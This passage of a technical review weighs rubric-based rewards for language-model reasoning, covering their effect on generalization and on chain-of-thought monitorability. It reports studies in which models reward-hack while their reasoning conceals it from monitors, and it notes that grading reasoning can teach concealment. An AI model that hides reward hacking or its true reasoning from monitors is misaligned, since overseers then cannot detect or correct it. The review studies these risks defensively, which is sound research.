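The objection applies most directly to RLCER. Sheng and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, then add a score between 0 and 1 for the chain of thought. A wrong answer always earns less than a correct one, but the difference in reward between two correct rollouts depends only on the text of the reasoning. One of their example criteria is that the reasoning should avoid "tangential explorations". A model can meet it by exploring less, or by exploring without writing it down. Their main experiments measure accuracy and rubric scores,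 but not whether a monitor can still detect misconduct.

The models trained with SRaR and AutoRubric write one text that serves as both working and explanation. Users can read everything the judge grades, so rewarding a complete derivation benefits them directly. But a monitor has no ungraded private text to read. To grade only the shown solution, a developer would first have to give the model a separate thinking phase.

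Separating the private reasoning from the graded solution does not fully protect the reasoning from the effects of training. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training on outputs alone can still make private reasoning look safer than the model's behavior. When a model learns to produce safe-looking outputs, its reasoning may come to look safe too. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking output more likely, and training then reinforces both. A rubric for the shown solution might similarly make the private reasoning look tidy and rigorous in a way that does not reflect how the model found its answer.

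### The case for rubrics despite this risk

Supporters of rubrics can reply that leaving the reasoning ungraded does not keep it honest. Outcome-only training can make answers contradict the reasoning more often, and grading the reasoning made such contradictions rarer in the experiments by Jia and colleagues. A monitor that relies on the reasoning will then mispredict the model's answer when the two disagree.

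Yan and Hewitt (2026) provide further support in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They trained three models on three tasks: keeping to a word limit, comparing two responses that people liked equally, and writing code. For each task, they rewarded one version of the model for following the instructions and another for something else, such as exceeding the word limit. They did not grade the reasoning in either case.

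Models trained with the mismatched reward hacked in 87% of test responses on average, compared with 5% for properly rewarded models. The mismatched models' reasoning mostly kept discussing the stated task, and a monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. The paper also scores the monitor by multiplying the share of the mismatched models' responses it flags by the share of the properly rewarded models' responses it clears. A perfect monitor would score 1, and a coin toss would score 0.25. The average score was 0.17, mainly because the monitor rarely flagged anything.

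These rewards were more extreme than an ordinary outcome reward. In the coding task, a program earned the reward only if it passed some tests and failed at least one, so a fully correct program earned nothing. Rewarding the right answer to a mathematics problem matches what the prompt asks for, even though it ignores the quality of the steps. The experiment shows that reasoning can conceal a hack even when it isn't graded, but it doesn't show that outcome rewards usually have this effect in mathematics.

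The reply is also weak because lower inconsistency between reasoning and answers after rubric training is not evidence of better monitorability. Reasoning can agree fully with an answer that the model took from a hint it didn't mention.

No published study appears to have trained the same model with and without rubrics and then compared how well a monitor detects its misconduct. The closest is by Wang and colleagues, who built known biases into rubric rewards. They had a language model look for evidence of hacking at 16 points in each of six runs by reading the reasoning and answers of three examples at each point. This tests how well a monitor can find the start of hacking during rubric training, but not whether the rubrics made the reasoning harder to monitor.

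### Practical options

For a model with a separate thinking phase, the most cautious option is to show the judge only the solution that the user sees. The private reasoning can then remain candid, and the user still gets a derivation that the judge has checked. But the rubric no longer directly corrects faults in the private reasoning.

Under ordinary GRPO, the solution's rubric score would still change the private reasoning, because every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. A developer can limit this by calculating the outcome and rubric advantages separately:

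$$\hat{A}_{\text{private}} = \hat{A}_{\text{outcome}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{solution}} = \hat{A}_{\text{outcome}} + \hat{A}_{\text{rubric}}$$

This is technically feasible, since SRaR already gives different advantages to different parts of a rollout. It stops the rubric from directly reinforcing private reasoning that precedes a high-scoring solution, but habits learned in the solution can still spread to the private text because the same model writes both.

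If the judge has to read the reasoning, its criteria should reward necessary steps and never penalize a model for admitting a guess or a gap. A simple test is to collect solutions that contain such admissions, delete only the admissions, and have the judge grade both versions. If the edited versions score higher, training with that judge will reward concealment. Criteria that penalize a wrong step must also penalize leaving that step out.

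Another option is to tell the model what the reward favors. Yan and Hewitt had a language model infer this from rollouts with different rewards, then put the description in the prompt during training. The trained models mentioned the actual reward more often in their reasoning, and monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. A rubric already partially describes the reward, so including it in the prompt might also help, though it could reveal the solution.

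Whichever text the judge grades, a developer can test monitorability before and after training and compare the result with a run that rewards only outcomes and starts from the same model. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of OpenAI's test datasets and scoring code. On the training tasks themselves, the most informative figure is the share of detected shortcuts that the reasoning does not mention, which Google reported. Finding those shortcuts requires evidence from outside the reasoning, such as stricter tests of the output or the causal tests described earlier.

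Automatic checks of what text each grader receives are also worthwhile. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded reasoning only after building a system to look for this, and by then the affected models were already in use.

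## Whether rubric supervision improves performance on new problems

Grading the reasoning costs compute and can make a model harder to monitor, so a developer needs to know what it adds on problems that were not in the training set. Such problems can be new in different ways:

- **Same kind:** unseen competition problems after training on competition mathematics.
- **Another subject:** chemistry or medicine questions after training on mathematics.
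- **Unfamiliar format:** a known problem with different numbers, or multiple-choice questions after training on written answers.

The table sorts the main results by test. Except in the last row, the baseline is the same starting model trained with an outcome reward. Some gains don't exactly match the figures beside them because of rounding.

| Test | Method and model | Baseline | With rubrics | Gain (points) | Test problems |
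|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Same kind, mathematics | SRaR, Qwen3-8B | 67.3% | 72.5% | 5.3 | 1,546 |
| Same kind, mathematics | SRaR, Qwen3-32B | 72.3% | 75.8% | 3.5 | 1,546 |
| Same kind, mathematics | RLCER, Qwen3-8B | 50.6% | 52.4% | 1.8 | 100 |
| Same kind, mathematics (Verified Pass@1,024) | Rubric Reward Model, Qwen3-4B | 26.7% | 62.6% | 35.9 | 30 |
| Same kind, several subjects | Rubric reward of RGR-GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B | 52.3% | 53.7% | 1.4 | 12 benchmarks |
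| Same kind, programming | SRaR, Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 59.3% | 0.4 | 4 benchmarks |
| Other subjects | RLCER, Qwen3-8B | 44.2% | 45.1% | 1.0 | 498 |
| Multiple choice after written answers | Rubrics as Rewards, Qwen2.5-7B | Judge without a rubric | Shown only in a chart | Up to 7% in relative terms | 198 |

### New problems of the same kind

Xie and colleagues ran the most extensive comparison. They trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics and averaged their accuracy over six other sets of mathematics problems:

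| Training | 8B model | 32B model |
|--|--|--|
| Outcome reward with GRPO | 58.54% | 61.65% |
| Outcome reward with DAPO | 67.26% | 72.31% |
| Rubric score for the whole response | 68.96% | 73.06% |
| SRaR | 72.53% | 75.81% |

DAPO is a refined version of GRPO, and the two rubric methods use its settings. Switching from GRPO to DAPO with the same outcome reward added 8.7 points for the smaller (8B) model and 10.7 for the larger one, more than SRaR added to DAPO. The measured gain from SRaR therefore depends heavily on the baseline. On the 8B model, it is 5.3 points over DAPO but would be 14 over plain GRPO.

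The paper reports no repeated runs, but its ablations come close. Xie and colleagues also trained the 8B model with two other judges, with only one type of criterion at a time, and with an outcome reward but no numbered steps. Their averages fall into these ranges:

| Reward | Runs | Lowest | Highest |
|--|--|--|--|
| Outcome only (DAPO) | 2 | 67.26% | 67.85% |
| Rubric score for the whole response | 4 | 67.69% | 68.96% |
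| SRaR | 6 | 70.86% | 72.53% |

Every SRaR run beat every run that used outcome-only training or scored whole responses, so its lead is unlikely to be due to luck. The lead may be smaller than the published one, which compares the best SRaR run with the weaker outcome-only run. Averaged over all the runs in the table, SRaR leads outcome-only training by about 3.9 points. This average slightly understates the full method's lead, because five of the six SRaR runs used a different judge or only some of the criteria. Scoring whole responses has no clear advantage over outcome-only training on this model.

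Results on single benchmarks are much less stable. The two outcome-only runs differ by 3.1 points on AIME 2024, and the six SRaR runs range from 58.5% to 66.5% on Minerva. This makes it hard to tell which problems benefit most. On the 8B model, SRaR's lead over whole-response scoring was 5.8 points on AIME 2025 and zero on Minerva. On the 32B model, it was 0.8 points on AIME 2025 and 6.6 on Minerva. Xie and colleagues report a strong correlation (0.91) between the number of steps a benchmark requires and SRaR's lead, but they calculated it from six benchmarks on the 8B model. The 32B model shows the opposite pattern on these two benchmarks, with a larger lead on Minerva, where solutions average 1.6 steps, than on AIME 2025, where they average 3.6.

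The paper also divides 674 Olympiad problems into five groups by difficulty. SRaR's lead over whole-response scoring grows from 0.7 points in the easiest group to 13.4 in the hardest. Each group has about 135 problems, so these leads amount to one problem and 18 problems. The gain on the hardest problems is probably real, but its size is uncertain by several points.

This result is harder to interpret because Xie and colleagues ranked problems by the length of the untrained model's responses, and more than half of that model's responses to AIME 2025 problems were repetitive loops. The "hardest" group may therefore contain many problems that tend to make a model loop, as well as mathematically hard ones. In that group, responses averaged 3,645 tokens for SRaR and 5,933 for the model trained with whole-response scores.

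The 32B model's training curves give some direct evidence that SRaR improves performance on new problems. Final accuracy on the training problems was similar for all three methods, between about 80% and 83%, but final accuracy on held-out problems was about 42% with DAPO, 43% with whole-response scoring and 47% with SRaR.

Gains from other rubric rewards are smaller. Bi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 10,000 questions from several subjects and tested it on 12 benchmarks. Their rubric reward, without the rollout revision used in the full RGR-GRPO method, raised the average by 1.4 points and did better than the outcome reward on nine benchmarks. The largest gains were in university-level physics (7.5 points) and mathematics (4.1 points), while accuracy fell by 2.3 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. For every method, they evaluated a checkpoint every 40 steps and reported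 the best one. Choosing the best of ten checkpoints by test score inflates all the results somewhat, especially those from unstable runs.

Xie and colleagues reimplemented the full RGR-GRPO method, including revision, for their own comparison. On the 8B model, it beat plain GRPO by 4.7 points but scored 4.0 points below DAPO, which uses no rubric.

*V-Rubrics* (2026) reports that, on problems with images, training with a rubric reward beat training with an answer-only reward from the same checkpoint. The gains were largest on questions that require knowledge or careful use of the image.

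### What 1,024 attempts can show

Mang and colleagues report the largest gain in the first table, but they used a different measure, Verified Pass@1,024. This is the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts has both a correct answer and reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it was 26.7% (8 problems) after outcome-only training and 62.6% (about 19 problems) after training with the Rubric Reward Model.

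Pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt, can improve just because a model more often writes solutions it could already find. Pass@1,024 better measures which problems a model can solve. A model that solves a problem soundly in one attempt out of 200 has a Pass@1 of 0.5% on that problem but a Pass@1,024 of 99%. The result therefore suggests that the rubric-trained model can find sound solutions to about 11 problems that the outcome-trained model almost never solves soundly.

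For the same reason, the measure is a poor guide to ordinary use. A problem the model solves soundly in half its attempts counts almost the same as one it solves soundly once in 200. Someone who asks only once is far more likely to get a sound solution to the first problem than to the second, and someone who samples 1,024 solutions still has to work out which ones are sound.

Much of the gain also appears when solutions are graded only on their final answers. The paper reports that the gap between standard and verified Pass@1,024 narrowed from 31.2 to 21.3 points, so standard Pass@1,024 must have risen from 57.9% to 83.9%, a gain of 26 points. The other 9.9 points come from the narrower gap, which means a larger share of the solved problems had at least one solution with acceptable reasoning.

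Errors by the judge probably do not explain the improvement, because Gemini missed more faults in the outcome-trained model's solutions than in the rubric-trained model's.

It is less clear whether rubric training added new solutions or only preserved ones the untrained model could already find. Outcome-only training can make a model's attempts less varied, so it loses solutions that the untrained model occasionally finds. Bi and colleagues saw a sign of this on university-level mathematics, where the untrained Qwen2.5-7B overtook the outcome-trained version at 64 attempts. Comparing Mang and colleagues' two trained models cannot rule out the same effect. Adding the untrained model to the comparison at 1,024 attempts would show whether rubric training produced solutions that the untrained model does not find.

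The rubric-trained model also did better on the other three benchmarks in the study, at every number of attempts, with and without verification. Two of these benchmarks were random samples of 50 problems, but the trend was similar when the researchers ran 32 attempts on the full sets, and again with an 8-billion-parameter model.

### Other subjects

RLCER provides a genuine test of transfer, because Sheng and colleagues trained only on mathematics and then tested on other subjects. GPQA-Diamond has 198 difficult science questions. SuperGPQA covers many graduate-level disciplines, and the researchers took 100 questions from each of three areas. The models answered every question 16 times:

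| Test | 4B, outcome only | 4B, RLCER | 8B, outcome only | 8B, RLCER |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| GPQA-Diamond | 44.16% | 44.91% | 46.56% | 48.77% |
| SuperGPQA engineering | 39.75% | 40.19% | 42.94% | 45.00% |
| SuperGPQA medicine | 28.50% | 31.63% | 38.31% | 36.50% |
| SuperGPQA science | 42.88% | 41.81% | 48.81% | 50.25% |

RLCER did better in six of the eight comparisons, with an average gain of 0.8 points for the smaller model and 1.0 for the larger. The results for single subjects are weak evidence. In medicine, RLCER lowered the larger model's accuracy by 1.8 points but raised the smaller model's by 3.1, while in science it raised the larger model's and lowered the smaller model's. With 100 questions and 16 responses to each, the standard error of a difference can be as high as 1.8 points from randomness in the responses alone, so the drop in medicine is not a good reason to conclude that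 RLCER harms medical reasoning.

Most of the transfer came from ordinary reinforcement learning. Outcome-only training on mathematics raised the 8B model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond from 31.7% to 46.6%, and the rubrics added another 2.2 points. Even the first gain may overstate how much scientific reasoning improved. Before this training, the 4B model scored 7.8%, where guessing among four options would give 25%, so it must often have failed to give a readable answer. Some of the later improvement may come from the models finishing their responses and stating a clear choice.

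Bi and colleagues tested transfer on medical and computer-science questions, which together made up less than 1% of their training data. Every training method raised scores on both tests, and RGR-GRPO scored highest. This again shows that reinforcement learning on other subjects helps, with or without rubrics.

SRaR's programming results answer a different question. Xie and colleagues wrote new rubrics for 12,000 programming problems and trained the 8B model on those, so the experiment tests whether the method works in another subject, not whether skills learned in mathematics carry over. The results were:

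| Benchmark | Outcome only | Whole-response rubric | SRaR |
|--|--|--|--|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 40.07% | 40.93% | 41.93% |
| HumanEval+ | 87.80% | 87.80% | 87.98% |
| MBPP+ | 77.25% | 75.13% | 76.60% |
| TACO | 30.69% | 29.52% | 30.72% |

The paper emphasizes that SRaR is best on three of the four benchmarks, but its lead over outcome-only training is 1.86 points on LiveCodeBench and almost nothing on the other two. On HumanEval+, which has 164 problems, the lead of 0.18 points is less than one problem. Whole-response rubrics did worse on average than no rubrics at all. One possible reason rubrics help so little on code is that a program has to pass many tests, so unsound work is less likely to earn the reward than when the answer is a single number.

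### Altered and unfamiliar formats

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on science questions with free-form answers, then tested it on a different format, the multiple-choice questions of GPQA-Diamond. The rubric-trained model scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge's overall marks. In Bi and colleagues' experiments, outcome-trained models of this size scored about 35% on the same test. From that level, a 7% relative gain would be about 2.5 percentage points, or five questions.

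The researchers ran the test ten times with the options in different orders, which guards against a preference for a particular letter. Their confidence intervals cover the variation between these runs but not the uncertainty from having only 198 questions and one trained model for each method.

The subject did not change, because the researchers chose training questions to match GPQA-Diamond's categories. They also did not train a model with an outcome reward. The experiment therefore shows that skills learned from rubrics carry over to a new format, but not that they carry over better than skills learned from correct answers alone. When a judge with a reference answer gave the overall marks, which is closer to an outcome reward, the rubrics' advantage was small.

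RLCER's tests also switched from calculated answers to multiple choice, but the subject matter changed at the same time. CLARITY kept its advantage on reformatted questions, but it rewards consistency and does not use rubrics.

A more demanding test would change a problem's details so that a remembered answer or a lucky shortcut fails. None of the experiments with SRaR, the Rubric Reward Model, RLCER or Rubrics as Rewards includes such a test, though it would be fairly easy to add. In the door problem, for example, changing the angle would expose a model that ignores the angle and divides the width by the side.

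The most informative result would be the drop in each model's accuracy from the original problems to the altered ones. Suppose an outcome-trained model and a rubric-trained model each solve 80% of the original problems, but the outcome-trained model solves 55% of the altered ones and the rubric-trained model solves 70%. The original benchmark would show no benefit from rubrics, although the rubric-trained model relies much less on features of the original problems. The altered problems need to be about as hard as the originals, since awkward numbers alone can lower accuracy.

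### Other explanations for the gains

Some of SRaR's improvement may come from reaching an answer more often. In the looping test on AIME 2025, responses that did not loop were about equally accurate after whole-response scoring and after SRaR. The SRaR-trained model did better overall because it looped less often and was more accurate when it did loop. The comparison is imperfect because this model may avoid looping on harder problems, which would lower the average accuracy of its non-looping responses. The tests also cut responses off at 10,240 tokens, so repeating them with a much higher limit would show how much of the gain depends on reaching an answer in time.

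With SRaR and the Rubric Reward Model, the policy may have learned mathematics from the stronger model that wrote the rubrics. This is less likely with RLCER, because its policy writes its own criteria and the outcome-only run started from the same checkpoint. RLCER's gains are also among the smallest, as one would expect if part of the benefit in the other studies came from the stronger model. However, the studies differ in too many ways to prove the connection.

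**Extra compute.** Most of these studies compare runs with the same number of training steps, but a step with a rubric uses more compute. RLCER is the clearest case, because the policy also writes a set of criteria for every rollout and trains on those texts. Sheng and colleagues report that their outcome-only run leveled off early, so more steps might not have helped. More rollouts per problem might have helped, but the paper does not test this.

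A separate experiment by Xie and colleagues has a similar flaw. They trained SRaR for one pass over random subsets of 1,000 to 16,000 problems, and accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 22.3% to 37.2% as the subset grew. They conclude that more rubrics help. But with 128 problems per step, the smallest subset gives about 8 training steps and the largest about 125, so the improvement may largely reflect longer training.

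**Test problems in pretraining data.** Qwen models' pretraining data appears to include some of the benchmark problems. The runs in each comparison start from the same model, so this overlap cannot create a difference between them by itself, but it can distort one. An outcome-trained model can earn its reward by recalling an answer, while a rubric-trained model may learn to write a valid derivation around the recalled answer, which raises its verified score without making it better at new problems. Testing on problems published after the model's release, such as AIME 2026 for Qwen3 (released in April 2025), would have avoided this.

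**The step format.** SRaR requires the policy to write numbered steps, but this format alone appears to contribute little to its gain. Outcome-only training reached 67.26% accuracy with numbered steps and 67.85% without them. The main text of the paper gives the second figure as the accuracy of SRaR without the format, but the appendix attributes it to an outcome-only DAPO run. The format does limit where the method applies, because SRaR cannot assign credit to steps that are not marked.

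### Better answers and better reasoning

Higher benchmark accuracy does not show that the reasoning improved. Sheng and colleagues report accuracy on other subjects without checking the reasoning steps, and Gunjal and colleagues do the same for GPQA-Diamond.

Xie and colleagues checked the steps in one response to each of 30 problems. A judge accepted 60.8% of the steps before training, 80.8% after training with whole-response scores and 85.2% after SRaR. They take the first figure as confirmation that outcome-only supervision lets errors accumulate. But that figure comes from the model before any of the study's training, and they did not check an outcome-trained model. Outcome-only training might also have raised the figure, since a model that solves more problems will usually write fewer wrong steps.

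Mang and colleagues' human labels allow a better comparison. Annotators examined the solutions with correct answers that each trained model wrote for problems from four benchmarks:

| Training | Sound reasoning | Faulty reasoning | All correct answers |
|--|--|--|--|
| Outcome reward | 251 | 152 | 403 |
| Rubric Reward Model | 304 | 153 | 457 |

If both models wrote the same number of solutions, as the study's design suggests, rubric training produced 54 more correct answers, and the number of sound solutions rose by 53. This is good evidence that the extra accuracy did not come from more shortcuts. The faulty share of correct answers fell because the model wrote more sound solutions, while the number of faulty ones hardly changed.

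Reasoning can also improve without raising accuracy. For example, the ranking reward tested by Jia and colleagues made contradictions much rarer on open-ended questions but left accuracy unchanged.

### Did sounder reasoning cause the gains?

None of these experiments shows that a model did better on new problems because its reasoning had become sounder. Rubric training may have improved performance and reasoning separately. Better problem-solving ability may also have made the reasoning sounder, since a model that can solve a problem has fewer gaps to fill with miracle steps.

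Bi and colleagues' ablation shows that a rubric can raise accuracy without grading the logic. Criteria that check only intermediate and final results produced 1.2 of the 1.4 points gained over the outcome reward. Partial credit for correct intermediate results probably explains most of this gain, because it gives the model something to learn from when every final answer in a group is wrong. However, the ablation is a poor test of whether the reasoning is sound, because a solution that meets every factual criterion earns full reward regardless of its logic.

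Two studies described earlier come closer, because they changed how training treats solutions with correct answers. Ding and colleagues penalized correct answers that followed an invalid step, and *PAPO* uses its rubric only to compare correct rollouts with each other. Both methods led to higher accuracy on competition problems than training on the outcome reward alone, and partial credit for wrong answers cannot explain either result.

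The gains could still have causes other than soundness. A judge that scores sound solutions higher may also score solutions higher for being complete, orderly or free of loops, and any of these qualities could help a model reach more correct answers. A useful control would rank the same correct solutions by a quality unrelated to soundness, such as brevity, and give that ranking the same weight in the reward. If the control run improved as much as the rubric run, soundness would probably not explain the gains.

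A second check would be to test the models on altered problems. Sound reasoning should help most where shortcuts stop working, so a rubric-trained model's lead should be larger on the altered versions than on the originals. If the lead came only from finishing more answers or from more frequent training signals, there would be no particular reason for it to grow.
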